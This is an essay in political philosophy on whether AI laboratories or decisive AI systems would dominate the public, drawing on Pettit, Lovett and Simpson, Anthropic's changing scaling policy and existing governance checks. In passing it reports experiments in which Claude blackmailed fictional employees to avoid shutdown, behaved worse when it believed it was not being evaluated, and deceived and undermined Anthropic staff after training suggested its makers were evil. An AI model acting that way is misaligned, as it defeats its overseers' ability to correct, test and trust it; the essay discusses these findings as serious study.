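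The founder could object that every constraint depends on somebody's character. A constitution protects nobody unless judges, soldiers and voters are willing to uphold it, so republicans seem to trust good character as much as he does, only in other people. This is partly right. But when a person restrains himself, the one who wants the forbidden thing also decides whether to allow it. If he changes, nothing is left to stop him, whereas a judge's resolve doesn't weaken just because a ruler's has. When other people can stop him, an abuse of power requires several of them to fail at once. This protection is weaker if they all owe their positions to the founder, or if he has replaced them with AI systems that follow his orders.

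Pettit remarks that an agent's ability to interfere may depend on how comfortable it is with intruding, which gives the founder's case some support. If he could never bring himself to turn a family out of its home, we might say that he lacks some of the power to do it. But people find cruelty hardest when they have to carry it out or watch. The obedient AI that gives the founder his power would also spare him much of this discomfort, because he could ask for the land and never learn what happened to the family.

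The controller's good character could still lead him to give the power away. If he set up a court that could overrule him and put his AI systems under its orders, the court would restrain him, rather than his own self-restraint.

### A pledge that its maker rewrote

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, made a promise that it could change. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment, first made in September 2023, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Under this version, if a model became dangerous before the necessary security was ready, the company would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the dangerous model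 from use or delete its weights, the numbers that training produces and without which the model cannot run.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

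Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The change was less abrupt than the two wordings suggest. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had already said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

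The new policy still contains pledges to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that could transform research in fields where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power. This pledge holds until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will also delay until it matches them. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

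Anthropic's pledge about having a lead comes closest to the case of the generous laboratory. A company far ahead of everyone cannot say that a pause would only let careless rivals overtake it, and Anthropic has accepted that this makes a difference. But its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessment is adequate, and the pledge ends when the company believes it has lost its lead. Because the pledge concerns catastrophes, a company could also keep it fully and still have everyone else in its power.

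### Who can release a promiser

If I promise to help a friend move house, I can break the promise, but only she can release me from it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that a sovereign, by contrast, is not subject to the laws he makes, because he can repeal them whenever he likes. A person bound only to himself, Hobbes reasoned, can always release himself.

Anthropic's policy falls somewhere between a promise to a friend and a law that a sovereign can repeal. Under both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. The public, whose safety the pledge concerned, has no vote. But the company cannot change the policy quietly, because it has undertaken to publish each new version and a record of the differences by the day it takes effect.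 Anthropic reports that version 3.2, in April 2026, let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and gave it a veto over who conducts them. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

Whether publicity makes a company keep its promises depends on what other people can do when they learn it has broken one. Customers can move to a competitor, staff can resign, and fear of being shunned may deter managers from breaking a promise in the first place. A promise binds more strongly when a third party can enforce it, as a court can enforce a contract or a law.

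Anthropic's record gives mixed evidence on whether promises can bind a controller. The company believes its earlier policy forced it to do work that it would otherwise have struggled to prioritise. If that is right, even a promise that its maker could rewrite had some effect, though this is the company's own assessment. But the company withdrew its general pledge before a less careful rival had tested it. Its leaders may have expected to lose less trust by changing the pledge than they would lose in business by keeping it, or they may sincerely have thought that keeping it would make the world less safe. Either way, a republican would object that the company rewrote the promise for reasons of its own, as a kindly master could, even if those reasons were good.

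Reputation also constrains a controller only if people can go elsewhere. The rivals that made Anthropic's pledge hard to keep are also the ones its customers and staff could leave for. A controller without rivals would find its promises easier to keep, but it would have much less to lose by breaking them.

### What Amodei says about AI companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, which he admits is awkward for him to say. He ranks them fourth, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries that host large data centres. The companies have huge amounts of computing power and know best how to use the models, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure,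 so much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or very suspicious. But Amodei thinks a company could use its products to brainwash its users. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, can adequately govern AI companies.

A company whose chief executive has written this could hardly claim later that it did not know about its power, so Pettit's knowledge condition would not excuse it.

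Amodei suggests that companies might publicly commit not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably, and not to use their products as propaganda for themselves. Such commitments would address a company's mastery over other people more directly than pledges about catastrophic risk do. He adds that companies might make them part of their corporate governance, which would help if managers then could not drop them on their own.

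Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, and on some models these account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. Nothing requires a company to keep such filters, and he worries that competitors will remove them to save money. He therefore wants laws that bind every company, beginning with rules on transparency.

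### A machine that could not want to harm us

Training might bind an AI controller where character and promises cannot, if it could settle in advance what the controller is able to want. Sparrow imagines a friendly superintelligence that will certainly never act against people, because it will never want to and will never want to change its own motives. He grants that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. But he concludes that people would still live at the machine's mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to.

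Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the machine were incapable of wanting to harm them. But he is unsure whether a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, and therefore as genuinely intelligent. He also warns that locking in a machine's motives would make its fixed idea of people's interests more likely to diverge from their own.

Luck argues that a machine can be an agent even if it cannot form some desires. He hopes that you are incapable of genuinely wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and this does not make you less of an agent. Sparrow could reply that a friendly machine would lack many desires, not just one. But the God in Luck's comparison cannot have any immoral or irrational desires, and people do not usually conclude that God is not an agent. Pettit's test also supports Luck, since a system that reliably pursues some goal in varying circumstances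 is an agent even if it cannot form other goals.

This weakens Sparrow's objection less than it might seem to, because the objection already needs the machine to be an agent. On Pettit's theory, only agents can dominate. It is still unclear whether an agent that could not want to interfere would have the power to interfere at will. Pettit describes a state's dominating power as that of an alien will that "might choose" between interfering and not interfering. A machine that could never choose to interfere doesn't fit this description, so a republican who follows Pettit should probably accept that it would not be a master.

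But a machine that could not want to harm people might still interfere with them for their own good. It might close a newspaper because it thought the paper was making its readers miserable, and it would then dominate them as any well-meaning dictator does. To stop being a master, the machine would have to be unable to override people's decisions, even to help them. It could then not stop anyone from building a terrible weapon, which was one of the best reasons for having a controller.

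Sparrow's worry about fixed motives is harder to answer. If engineers in 1850 had built a machine with a permanent standard of what was good for people, they might sincerely have made it stop married women from owning property. Later generations would have wanted to correct it. If the engineers' successors alone could do so, they would be the real masters. If nobody could, everyone would be stuck with the opinions of 1850. If the public could, their freedom would depend on that power to correct the machine, not on its fixed motives.

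Nobody yet knows how to fix an AI's motives so firmly that it could never seriously breach its principles. Amodei describes an experiment in which Claude learned of a plan to shut it down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. Models from the other major developers often did the same. He compares training a model to growing something rather than building it, and his stated goal for 2026 was that Claude should "almost never" go against the spirit of the principles Anthropic trains it on. If a model broke its principles in one decision in a million, and its copies made a billion decisions a day, there would still be a thousand breaches a day, though most might be trivial. Someone who cares only about the probability of interference could accept a low enough rate of serious breaches, but Sparrow's argument requires that such breaches be impossible.

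A developer also cannot establish the limit by testing alone. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. He hopes that research into how models work internally will help reveal what tests miss.

### An AI that refuses its maker

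Training could also limit the people who control an AI. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Amodei points out that this restrains today's autocracies, because there is often a limit to how inhumanely people will act. Obedient AI would remove that restraint, but training AI to refuse some orders might restore it.

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Amodei describes it as mostly high-level principles and values, with a small number of absolute prohibitions. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

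If every copy of Claude kept to this, a founder who wanted to seize power could not use Claude to do it. But he could try to change Claude. Anthropic writes the constitution and has replaced earlier versions, and publishing a constitution does not prevent a company from training another model without one. A soldier's conscience is a better check on his general, because the general did not write it and cannot quickly replace it.

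Some of Anthropic's other plans would make secret retraining harder. Once its models can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic intends to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from the public constitution. It also recommends that developers across the industry stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting round the rules on how they may use the company's own models, but says it cannot promise to follow this recommendation alone. The searches would depend on the company's own staff and AI systems, so they would protect people better against one rogue executive than against the whole leadership acting together.

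It is also not clear that people should want an AI that readily defies its maker. In another experiment that Amodei describes, Claude received training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. When Anthropic's employees gave it instructions, it deceived them and worked against them, believing that it should undermine evil people. People might hope an AI controlled by a tyrant would do something similar, but here Claude was acting on a belief about its makers that came from its training data.

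Many copies of a model would not protect against such mistakes as well as many soldiers do. Some soldiers will refuse an order that others obey, but every copy of a model may make the same mistake. Amodei thinks the problem extends beyond a single model, because companies share training techniques that could fail in similar ways.

An AI that only declines to help is less dangerous than one that resists. If Claude refuses to write a plan for a coup, that doesn't stop the founder from writing one himself. An AI that could stop him would need power over him, and people would then have to ask what restrained the AI.

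This distinction will be harder to maintain as AI does more of the work of building AI. Amodei thinks models may be only a year or two from building their successors on their own. Suppose Anthropic's leaders then ordered Claude to train a successor that would help them seize power. If Claude complied, the check would fail when people needed it. If it refused, and no engineers could still do the work without it, Claude would be deciding what the company could build.

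## What would make a controller's power non-arbitrary

A conscience, a pledge or a trained refusal restrains a controller only as long as the controller, or whoever trains it, leaves the restraint in place. Republicans look for restraints that someone else controls. They can accept the power of judges, tax inspectors and central bankers, who interfere with people every day, often with wide discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Federal Reserve, to which the US Congress has given discretion over certain policies. This makes nobody less free so long as the bank has to answer to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use. Republicans have given three accounts of what makes power non-arbitrary: something forces its holder to serve people's interests, known rules limit it, or the people affected control it.

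### Interests, rules and control

In 1997 Pettit held that power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to track the interests of the people it affects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he later explained that he meant the interests people avow or are ready to avow, so it is not up to rulers or philosophers to say what they are. Pettit has since replaced this account, but Arnold and Harris's *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) argues that he should have kept it. In their version, the interests that count are those that everyone shares as a citizen. Frank Lovett, another republican philosopher, objects that a worry about domination might then become only a worry about what the common good is. Another objection is that people will always disagree about the common good, so some will experience power exercised in its name as somebody else's will.

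Tracking what people say they want protects them only if they form those wants independently of the controller. A laboratory whose models talked to everybody for hours a day could persuade people to want what it already planned to do, and then give it to them. Pettit could call this interference if the models lied, but tireless and honest persuasion might have much the same result. The philosopher Cécile Laborde appeals instead to the interests that people have reason to value, whether or not they do value them. By that standard, we could say that the laboratory dominated even people who had come to love its plans, but somebody would have to decide what people have reason to value.

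Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, argues that republicans should define arbitrariness by procedure rather than substance. On his account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. A constraint is reliable if it would hold through a wide range of changes in circumstances. He thinks democracy may be the best way to secure such constraints, but he doesn't make it part of the definition. Suppose an enforced rule forbids a man to whip his servant but still lets him put her in the stocks. She had no say in the rule and may hate what it allows, but she depends a little less on his whims.

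By 2012 Pettit was defining arbitrary power as power that the people affected do not control. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. When she asks for a drink at midnight and he refuses, he interferes with her choice, but he is not her master, because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her. If he had taken the key on his own initiative because he thought she drank too much, he would have dominated her, even if he refused her on exactly the same nights. For a state's power to be non-arbitrary, Pettit requires that citizens share equally in controlling how the state uses it.

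Arnold and Harris doubt that the example shows secure control. As they read Pettit, Bob returns the key because his relationship with Andrea matters to him, and a government listens to its citizens because it fears a revolt. Bob might stop caring about Andrea, and the government might decide that its citizens were too timid to rebel. This is a good objection, but Andrea can meet it by finding a locksmith, which gives her control whether or not Bob remains fond of her. If a controller obeyed public votes purely out of affection for the public, the public would have no such alternative and would lose control if that affection ended.

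### Rules that the powerful write

Lovett imagines a society in which one group has gained most of the power and uses it over everyone else for its own benefit. The other groups are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway.

On Lovett's account, the powerful group now dominates the others less than it did. He once accepted a similar conclusion about apartheid and Jim Crow segregation in the American South. He thought such regimes might cease to dominate people if officials kept strictly to explicit rules, though he could still condemn them on other grounds. On Pettit's 2012 account, the weaker groups remain dominated because they have no control over the rules. They also remain dominated on his 1997 account, because the judges hold the powerful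 group to its own code, not to the interests of the people who live under it.

Arnold and Harris object to Lovett's account with the example of a rule that requires a school to expel minority students. A school that followed the rule exactly would be acting within a known and effective constraint, so on Lovett's account its power would not be arbitrary. Lovett could reply that the rule is unjust for some reason other than domination. Arnold and Harris answer that most republicans place non-domination at the core of justice, so saying that a rule removes domination is high praise. Their answer has less force against someone who thinks domination is one evil among many.

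The case looks less puzzling if we separate the powerful group from its members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. Rules can stop each member from acting on his own judgement while the group still sets the rules as it sees fit. If apartheid's officials had kept strictly to its rules, none of them could have treated a black resident however he liked, but white voters could still have changed the rules without consulting her. Lovett's account explains how the rules would have protected her from the officials, and Pettit's explains why they would not have protected her from the voters.

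A laboratory might make its power partly non-arbitrary if its directors published a code that bound every engineer and every model, and let independent judges enforce it. No engineer could then cut off a critic's allowance out of spite. But the directors could still amend the code to exclude critics, and the judges would have to enforce the amendment.

Pettit's two accounts also conflict when a person has good laws but no vote. Arnold and Harris discuss whether someone should stay at home, where she has a say, or move to Sweden, where the laws protect her interests. A defender of control would advise her to stay, because in Sweden she would rely on the beneficence of Swedish politicians. Arnold and Harris reply that laws which effectively protect her interests already forbid officials to interfere with her arbitrarily. But something has to stop the politicians from changing those laws. If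 Swedish voters do this, she is relying on other people's control and on their interests staying close to hers.

### Pettit's remedies for a state

Pettit has worked out in some detail what control of a state would require, considering separately its powers to stop people from leaving, to single them out and to choose whatever laws it likes.

Pettit thinks a state's power to keep people in is fairly easy to remove, since citizens can uphold a constitutional ban on closing the borders to those who want to leave. He doesn't hold it against any particular state that everyone has to live under some state. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), he argues that a state that gave up its power would expect other states to take over its people and territory, so its decision to remain in existence isn't voluntary.

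Pettit uses this argument only to explain why states go on existing, and he still asks how each state exercises its power. A laboratory that kept its lead on the same grounds, because somebody worse would otherwise take its place, could still put that lead under public control. People also could not emigrate from a controller with worldwide reach. The closest equivalent to an open border would be the ability to refuse the laboratory's services without losing one's income, bank account or medical care, which would require other suppliers or at least an office with human staff.

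Pettit's remedy for the power to single people out is the rule of law. Laws must be general and fairly stable, and every agency must interpret them in the same way. People must be able to find out what the laws are, understand them and live by them. He thinks these constraints would probably hold only if the constitution also divided power between bodies that check one another, including at least an independent judiciary.

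A state can single out even a large company. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though Anthropic's model was supporting US military operations in Iran at the time. Segal reads this as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. If he is right, the rule of law should have prevented it, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's position on weapons.

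AI could make equal treatment easier or harder to secure. A model can apply one rule consistently to millions of cases. It can also treat each of millions of people differently with little extra effort, and its engineers could hide an exception that nobody would find by reading the published rule. Judges would therefore need to examine the system itself. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay on OpenAI's blog that gives only his own views, Dean Ball (2026) proposes that people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. This would help because a controller cannot single out a user it cannot identify. Ball also wants high-stakes actions by AI systems to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, so that a court would know whom to summon.

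A state that let people leave and treated them all alike could still impose whatever laws it chose. Pettit's remedy is democracy. Citizens need to select who governs, by electing legislators and keeping watch over other appointments, and be able to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and in the streets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contestation requires that officials give reasons the public can debate, that everyone has an equal opportunity to object, and that impartial bodies hear the objections. Republicans disagree about whether those bodies should include courts with strong powers to review legislation.

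A laboratory makes decisions much like laws when it chooses what its models will refuse to do or who gets the most capable ones. Even if it published these decisions and applied them equally to everyone, it could still be dominating people, because nobody else had any part in making them. To avoid this on Pettit's account, it would have to give reasons, let another body hear appeals, and accept that other people could replace the decision-makers.

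### When losing is only bad luck

Popular control has to protect each person as well as the public as a whole, and Pettit's standard for this is the *tough-luck test*. Suppose the state decides to build a prison in someone's backyard. If she shares equally in an adequate system of control, she has good reason to think that the decision was bad luck and didn't depend on the authorities' hostility or indifference. She may still campaign against it. As with Pettit's eyeball test, the standard is whether she has good reason to think this, so someone who loses and suspects a plot can be mistaken. The decision can pass the test even if some officials disliked her, provided that the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without their hostility.

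Suppose a laboratory with decisive power has to put a noisy power station beside one of a hundred villages, and it draws lots. The losing villagers are told that nobody picked them out of spite. But the laboratory chose to draw lots, and it could have skipped the draw or repeated it until a village it disliked came up. The villagers have good reason to blame luck only if someone else can make the laboratory hold a single, honest draw.

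AI could make such decisions easier to check in one respect. An auditor with full access to a model could remove the villagers' criticisms of the laboratory from the record, run the model many more times and see whether its choice changed. This would be better evidence of whether hostility influenced the choice than people can usually get about a human official, whose decisions nobody can rerun. But the auditor would need access that the laboratory could not withdraw.

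### An allowance, a contract, a court and a vote

The generous laboratory pays everyone an income and could stop at any time. Suppose people gain protection in stages. First, the laboratory signs a contract with each of them. Next, the legislature turns the payments into a right that people can enforce in a court the laboratory does not control. Finally, the public gains the power to replace the laboratory's directors. The table shows how much of the laboratory's arbitrary power each step removes under the three accounts.

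| Step | Forced to serve people's interests (Pettit 1997) | Limited by known rules (Lovett) | Controlled by the people affected (Pettit 2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable allowance | None, since it can stop serving them | None, since no rule binds it | None |
| Contract | Some, if somebody can make it pay | Some, if somebody enforces the terms | A little, since people can insist on terms that it wrote |
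| Right in an independent court | Its power over their income | Its power to stop or vary payments at will | The same, if the people share control of the law |
| Public power to replace directors | More, since directors must now keep most people satisfied | Little, unless rules also bind the new directors | Much of what is left, if people can also contest decisions |

The contract may achieve very little. If the laboratory appoints the arbitrator, or can change the terms at a month's notice, it has given up hardly any power. People with no other income would probably sign any contract it offered, so their signatures would not show that they controlled the terms. But a contract on fair terms, with somebody to enforce it, would protect a critic's allowance, because the laboratory would owe her the money whatever she said.

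A right that people can enforce in an independent court makes that protection secure. On Lovett's account, most of the laboratory's arbitrary power over the payments has now gone. But the court can protect only what the law covers. Suppose the allowance is £1,000 a month and the laboratory also sells most of what people need. If it raises its prices by 25 per cent, the allowance will buy only what £800 bought before, and the court will have no grounds to object. Legislators could regulate prices too, but the laboratory would still make many other decisions that no rule covered. Relying on the court also assumes that somebody could enforce its orders, which is doubtful if the laboratory has a decisive lead.

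The power to replace the directors helps with these other decisions because people need not foresee each one. Lovett has less reason to welcome the change, because new directors would have as much discretion as the old ones, and voters might dismiss directors for reasons that no known rule restricted. Arnold and Harris also point out that a vote by itself is only a fair procedure, which cannot prevent laws that dominate people. If most voters didn't care what happened to a small unpopular group, directors could cut off its payments and keep their jobs, so the group would still need the court after the public had gained the vote.

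A larger allowance could not replace any of these steps. Pettit distinguishes theories that justify a state's power by its benefits, by the expertise and virtue of its staff, or by requiring that it not impose an independent will on its citizens. He thinks republicans should accept only the last kind. The laboratory's defenders would use the first kind of justification, and a very wise AI's defenders would use the second. Pettit could accept all their claims about money and wisdom and still deny that the power was justified, since he thinks even an illegitimate state might establish a broadly just society.

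Legitimacy also affects how people may resist. According to Pettit, people who object to a legitimate state's laws should contest them within the system, through elections, courts, protests or civil disobedience. If the state is not legitimate, they may seek to change the whole regime, provided the consequences are acceptable. By the same reasoning, people who received only a revocable allowance from the laboratory would be entitled to try to overthrow its rule, however generous it was. Once they shared control of the laboratory, they would have to work through the court and the vote. A well-meaning laboratory thus has its own reason to want these checks, because they give its opponents a duty to oppose it peacefully.

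### The checks that exist in October 2026

Some of these steps already have counterparts at AI companies, none of which yet holds decisive power. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees would come to choose a majority of the company's board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, although the two boards shared most of their members when this structure took effect in October 2025.

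In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press called it an accord to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

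Companies cannot opt out of legislation so easily. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026.

| Check | Who can trigger it? | Can the company end it? | Do the people affected have a say? |
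|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | Its shareholders can, by a large enough majority | No |
| OpenAI's foundation | The foundation's board | Not without the foundation | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, by admitting them | Yes, while they rest on a pledge | No |
| White House accord | The companies, and whoever the president appoints to oversee it | Yes, since it is voluntary | Only American voters, indirectly |
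| EU AI Act fines | The European Commission | No | Only EU voters, indirectly |
| Illinois SB 315 audits | State officials, by enforcing the law | No | Only Illinois voters, indirectly |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials, by enforcing the law | No | Only New York voters, indirectly |

The trust and the foundation have something like the power to replace directors, but the public does not choose the people who hold that power. Like a board that can dismiss a chief executive, they protect people from the managers but not from misuse of their own power. Voters have some influence over the officials who enforce the laws. Those officials can fine a company or examine its conduct, but they cannot put anyone else in charge of it.

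Lovett would have more reason to approve of the laws than of the other checks, because they are public rules that the companies cannot rewrite. But the laws leave companies free to make most of their own decisions about what to build and whom to serve. Fines also don't physically stop a company from breaking the rules, and one that expected to gain decisive power by doing so might willingly pay 3 per cent of its turnover.

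The evaluators working inside the company could also help the public by giving officials an independent account of its models. Segal says that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than the regulators do, and compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government put into nondefence AI research in the 2025 financial year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. An official who learns about a model only from its maker can hardly contest what the maker says about it. The evaluators would have to be free to publish their account, because if they could report only to the company, they would be closer to advisers.

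Ball takes from James Madison the warning that written limits, or "parchment barriers", cannot stop people who want power. He fears that automated armies and bureaucracies could leave people powerless even if they still voted, and concludes that centres of power must check one another. Republicans can agree, since Pettit also relies on divided powers. But a company and a government might check each other while both ignoring everyone else, so a balance of power satisfies Pettit only if people have some control over the bodies involved.

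### When the public chooses badly

Giving the public control might only replace one master with a much larger one. Kolodny, drawing on Thomas Simpson, objects that a people able to check the state would be an unchecked body that could dominate any citizen. Pettit replies that the people are a team that can carry out the plans a constitution gives them, such as voting a government out, and none of those plans is for attacking a particular person. Drivers can all avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a plan for attacking cyclists together. Kolodny thinks the people could instead stop checking the state and let it attack someone. Pettit answers that a plan for checking the state doesn't give people a plan for stopping together.

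Pettit's reply seems too optimistic about elections. A party can supply the missing plan by campaigning on a promise to persecute somebody, and then only the courts and the rest of the constitution could stop it. Pettit admits that people might use their democratic powers to change the constitution, as Americans did in 1787, but he treats this as a power they might come to have. AI could make that power easier to acquire by helping millions of strangers coordinate at short notice. If the public could also instruct a decisive AI system directly, the public would be very close to the body that Simpson and Kolodny fear. This is a reason to let voters choose and dismiss the directors but not vote on whether a particular person keeps her allowance.

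The public may also be unwise. It could dismiss careful directors because they were dull, or demand a dangerous model because a rival country had one. But popular control does not require the public to make every decision. Andrea told Bob to ignore her pleas because she expected to want the wrong thing at midnight. Voters could likewise require a delay or a supermajority before anyone relaxed the safety rules for a dangerous system. They would still be in control, because they had chosen the requirement and could abolish it by the same slow procedure.

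Delays affect good decisions as well as bad ones, and a serious mistake made with decisive AI power might be impossible to reverse. Someone who cares only about the probability of interference could therefore prefer a body of careful experts whom the public could not remove. Republicans have to say how much extra danger they would accept so that the public could remove the experts. Pettit's test does not settle this, because a disaster that followed from a fair vote might count as tough luck for everybody.

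Capture is a different problem, because a few people get the decisions they want while the public appears to be in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines corruption as advancing a personal or sectional interest at the expense of the public good. Not every inequality of power has this effect. In *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, Sean Ingham points out that elected officials always have more power than other citizens. He argues that concentrated power is incompatible with democracy when it gives some people greater arbitrary power to influence decisions according to their own idiosyncratic preferences. By this standard, a laboratory may advise a regulator about a technology it understands better than anyone, but it has captured the regulator if it can get the decisions it wants whether or not it has reasons that would persuade the public.

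A laboratory will find it harder to capture its regulators if officials must publish their reasons and the state funds experts who don't hope for a job there. These measures do little to stop a government from capturing the laboratory. Segal says that the United States has no predictable balance of power between AI firms and the state, whereas in China the Communist Party is plainly in command, and he counts the stability of that relationship as one of China's competitive advantages. A republican also wants constraints that last, but voters have no more control over a laboratory that reliably obeys a party they cannot remove than over one that obeys its founder.

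## Whether anyone could still check a decisive power

A court can protect a critic's allowance and voters can replace a laboratory's directors only if someone can force the laboratory to comply. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and the economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI makes the question pressing again. In his view, people have focused on whether humans can control AI and neglected who will control the humans in charge of it.

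The standard republican answer is that the state protects each citizen from the others, and the citizens together protect each one from the state. Thomas Simpson, who raised the coalition problem, thinks this answer is self-defeating.

### Three kind masters

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters. None of them can interfere with him alone, but any two can together. At first one master is eager to interfere and the other two, who are kind, refuse to help her. The slave is at the mercy of both kind masters, since either could change her mind and help. If the eager master becomes kind as well, the slave is safer, but he would still be wise to flatter all three, and Pettit treats a need to flatter as a sign of unfreedom. Only one master's intentions have changed, and on Pettit's account a change in intentions cannot free anybody.

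Simpson's real-life version is a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. An angry Brahmin is looking for help to attack him. If every villager then sincerely gave up caste prejudice, the Dalit could stop worrying, but only because the villagers' attitudes had changed.

The argument against republicans runs from there in five steps.

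1. The state can interfere with anyone, so people are free only if somebody else controls it.
2. In the last resort that somebody has to be the people.
3. No citizen can stop the state alone, so the power to stop it belongs to citizens acting together, and they have it even before they start to act.
4. If people who have not yet joined forces can hold a power in this way, so can the three kind masters, and so can any group of neighbours strong enough to overwhelm one person.
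5. Only goodwill holds such groups back, and goodwill is not enough for republican freedom.

If a republican denies that the kind masters have this power, they must also deny that the people have it, and then everyone is dominated by the state. If they grant it to both, everyone is dominated by their neighbours, including kings and generals, because a large enough group could overpower them too.

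Simpson defends the third step with the example of holidaymakers who could link arms to reach a drowning swimmer. If somebody shouts "Can we save him?" before anyone has linked arms, the right answer is yes, although nobody there could save him alone. He concludes that nobody can be free without relying on other people's civic virtue, by which he means at least their settled unwillingness to gang up on one another. He thinks older republicans such as Machiavelli understood this better than Pettit does.

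Kolodny's version needs fewer premises than Simpson's. Simpson starts from the republicans' need for a powerful people, so a republican who gave up on popular control could avoid his conclusion. Kolodny starts from the mere possibility that everyone else, including companies, will turn against you, and nobody can escape that possibility.

### The runner in the park

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept nearly all of Simpson's argument, including his claim that self-restraint does not remove domination. They object to his inference from one collective power to all the others.

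Lovett and Pettit place the people between a crowd of shoppers, who can push up a price without anybody intending it, and a corporation, which can form judgements and turn its efforts to almost anything. They group the people with consumers who organise a boycott and, like Simpson, call such a group a team. A team acts together for a limited purpose and has no standing ability to decide what to do next. Pettit's later distinction between bodies that make plans and teams that carry out ready-made ones explains this limit.

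To show when a group has power over someone, Lovett and Pettit describe a woman who runs the same route through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours are strong enough to overpower her together, but none could do it alone. Even if two of them would both like to attack her, they can't as things stand, because neither knows what the other wants and they have no agreed time or place. In a healthy society, asking around for an accomplice would be dangerous. So a group has the power to interfere only if its members know that they share the wish to do so, or would know it if they did, and can all see a way to act on it. A group that meets these conditions dominates the runner even if nobody in it currently wishes her harm.

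Citizens of a working democracy can meet both conditions against their government. They know that others will back a protest against abuse, civic groups watch officials and can organise a response, and everybody knows what to do because they remember past protests. They don't learn from any of this how to attack a runner, just as drivers don't learn how to attack cyclists from the rules of the road. Lovett and Pettit add that the habits that make people ready to resist an abusive government would also lead them to condemn anyone who tried to raise a mob.

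### How far the reply succeeds

The reply defeats the claim that republican freedom is impossible, because the same people can have one collective power and lack another. Simpson's beach example even supports the reply. The holidaymakers meet both conditions, because they can all see the swimmer and hear one another, and the way to reach him is obvious. If they had been strangers scattered along a coast in the dark, it would be much less natural to say that they could save him.

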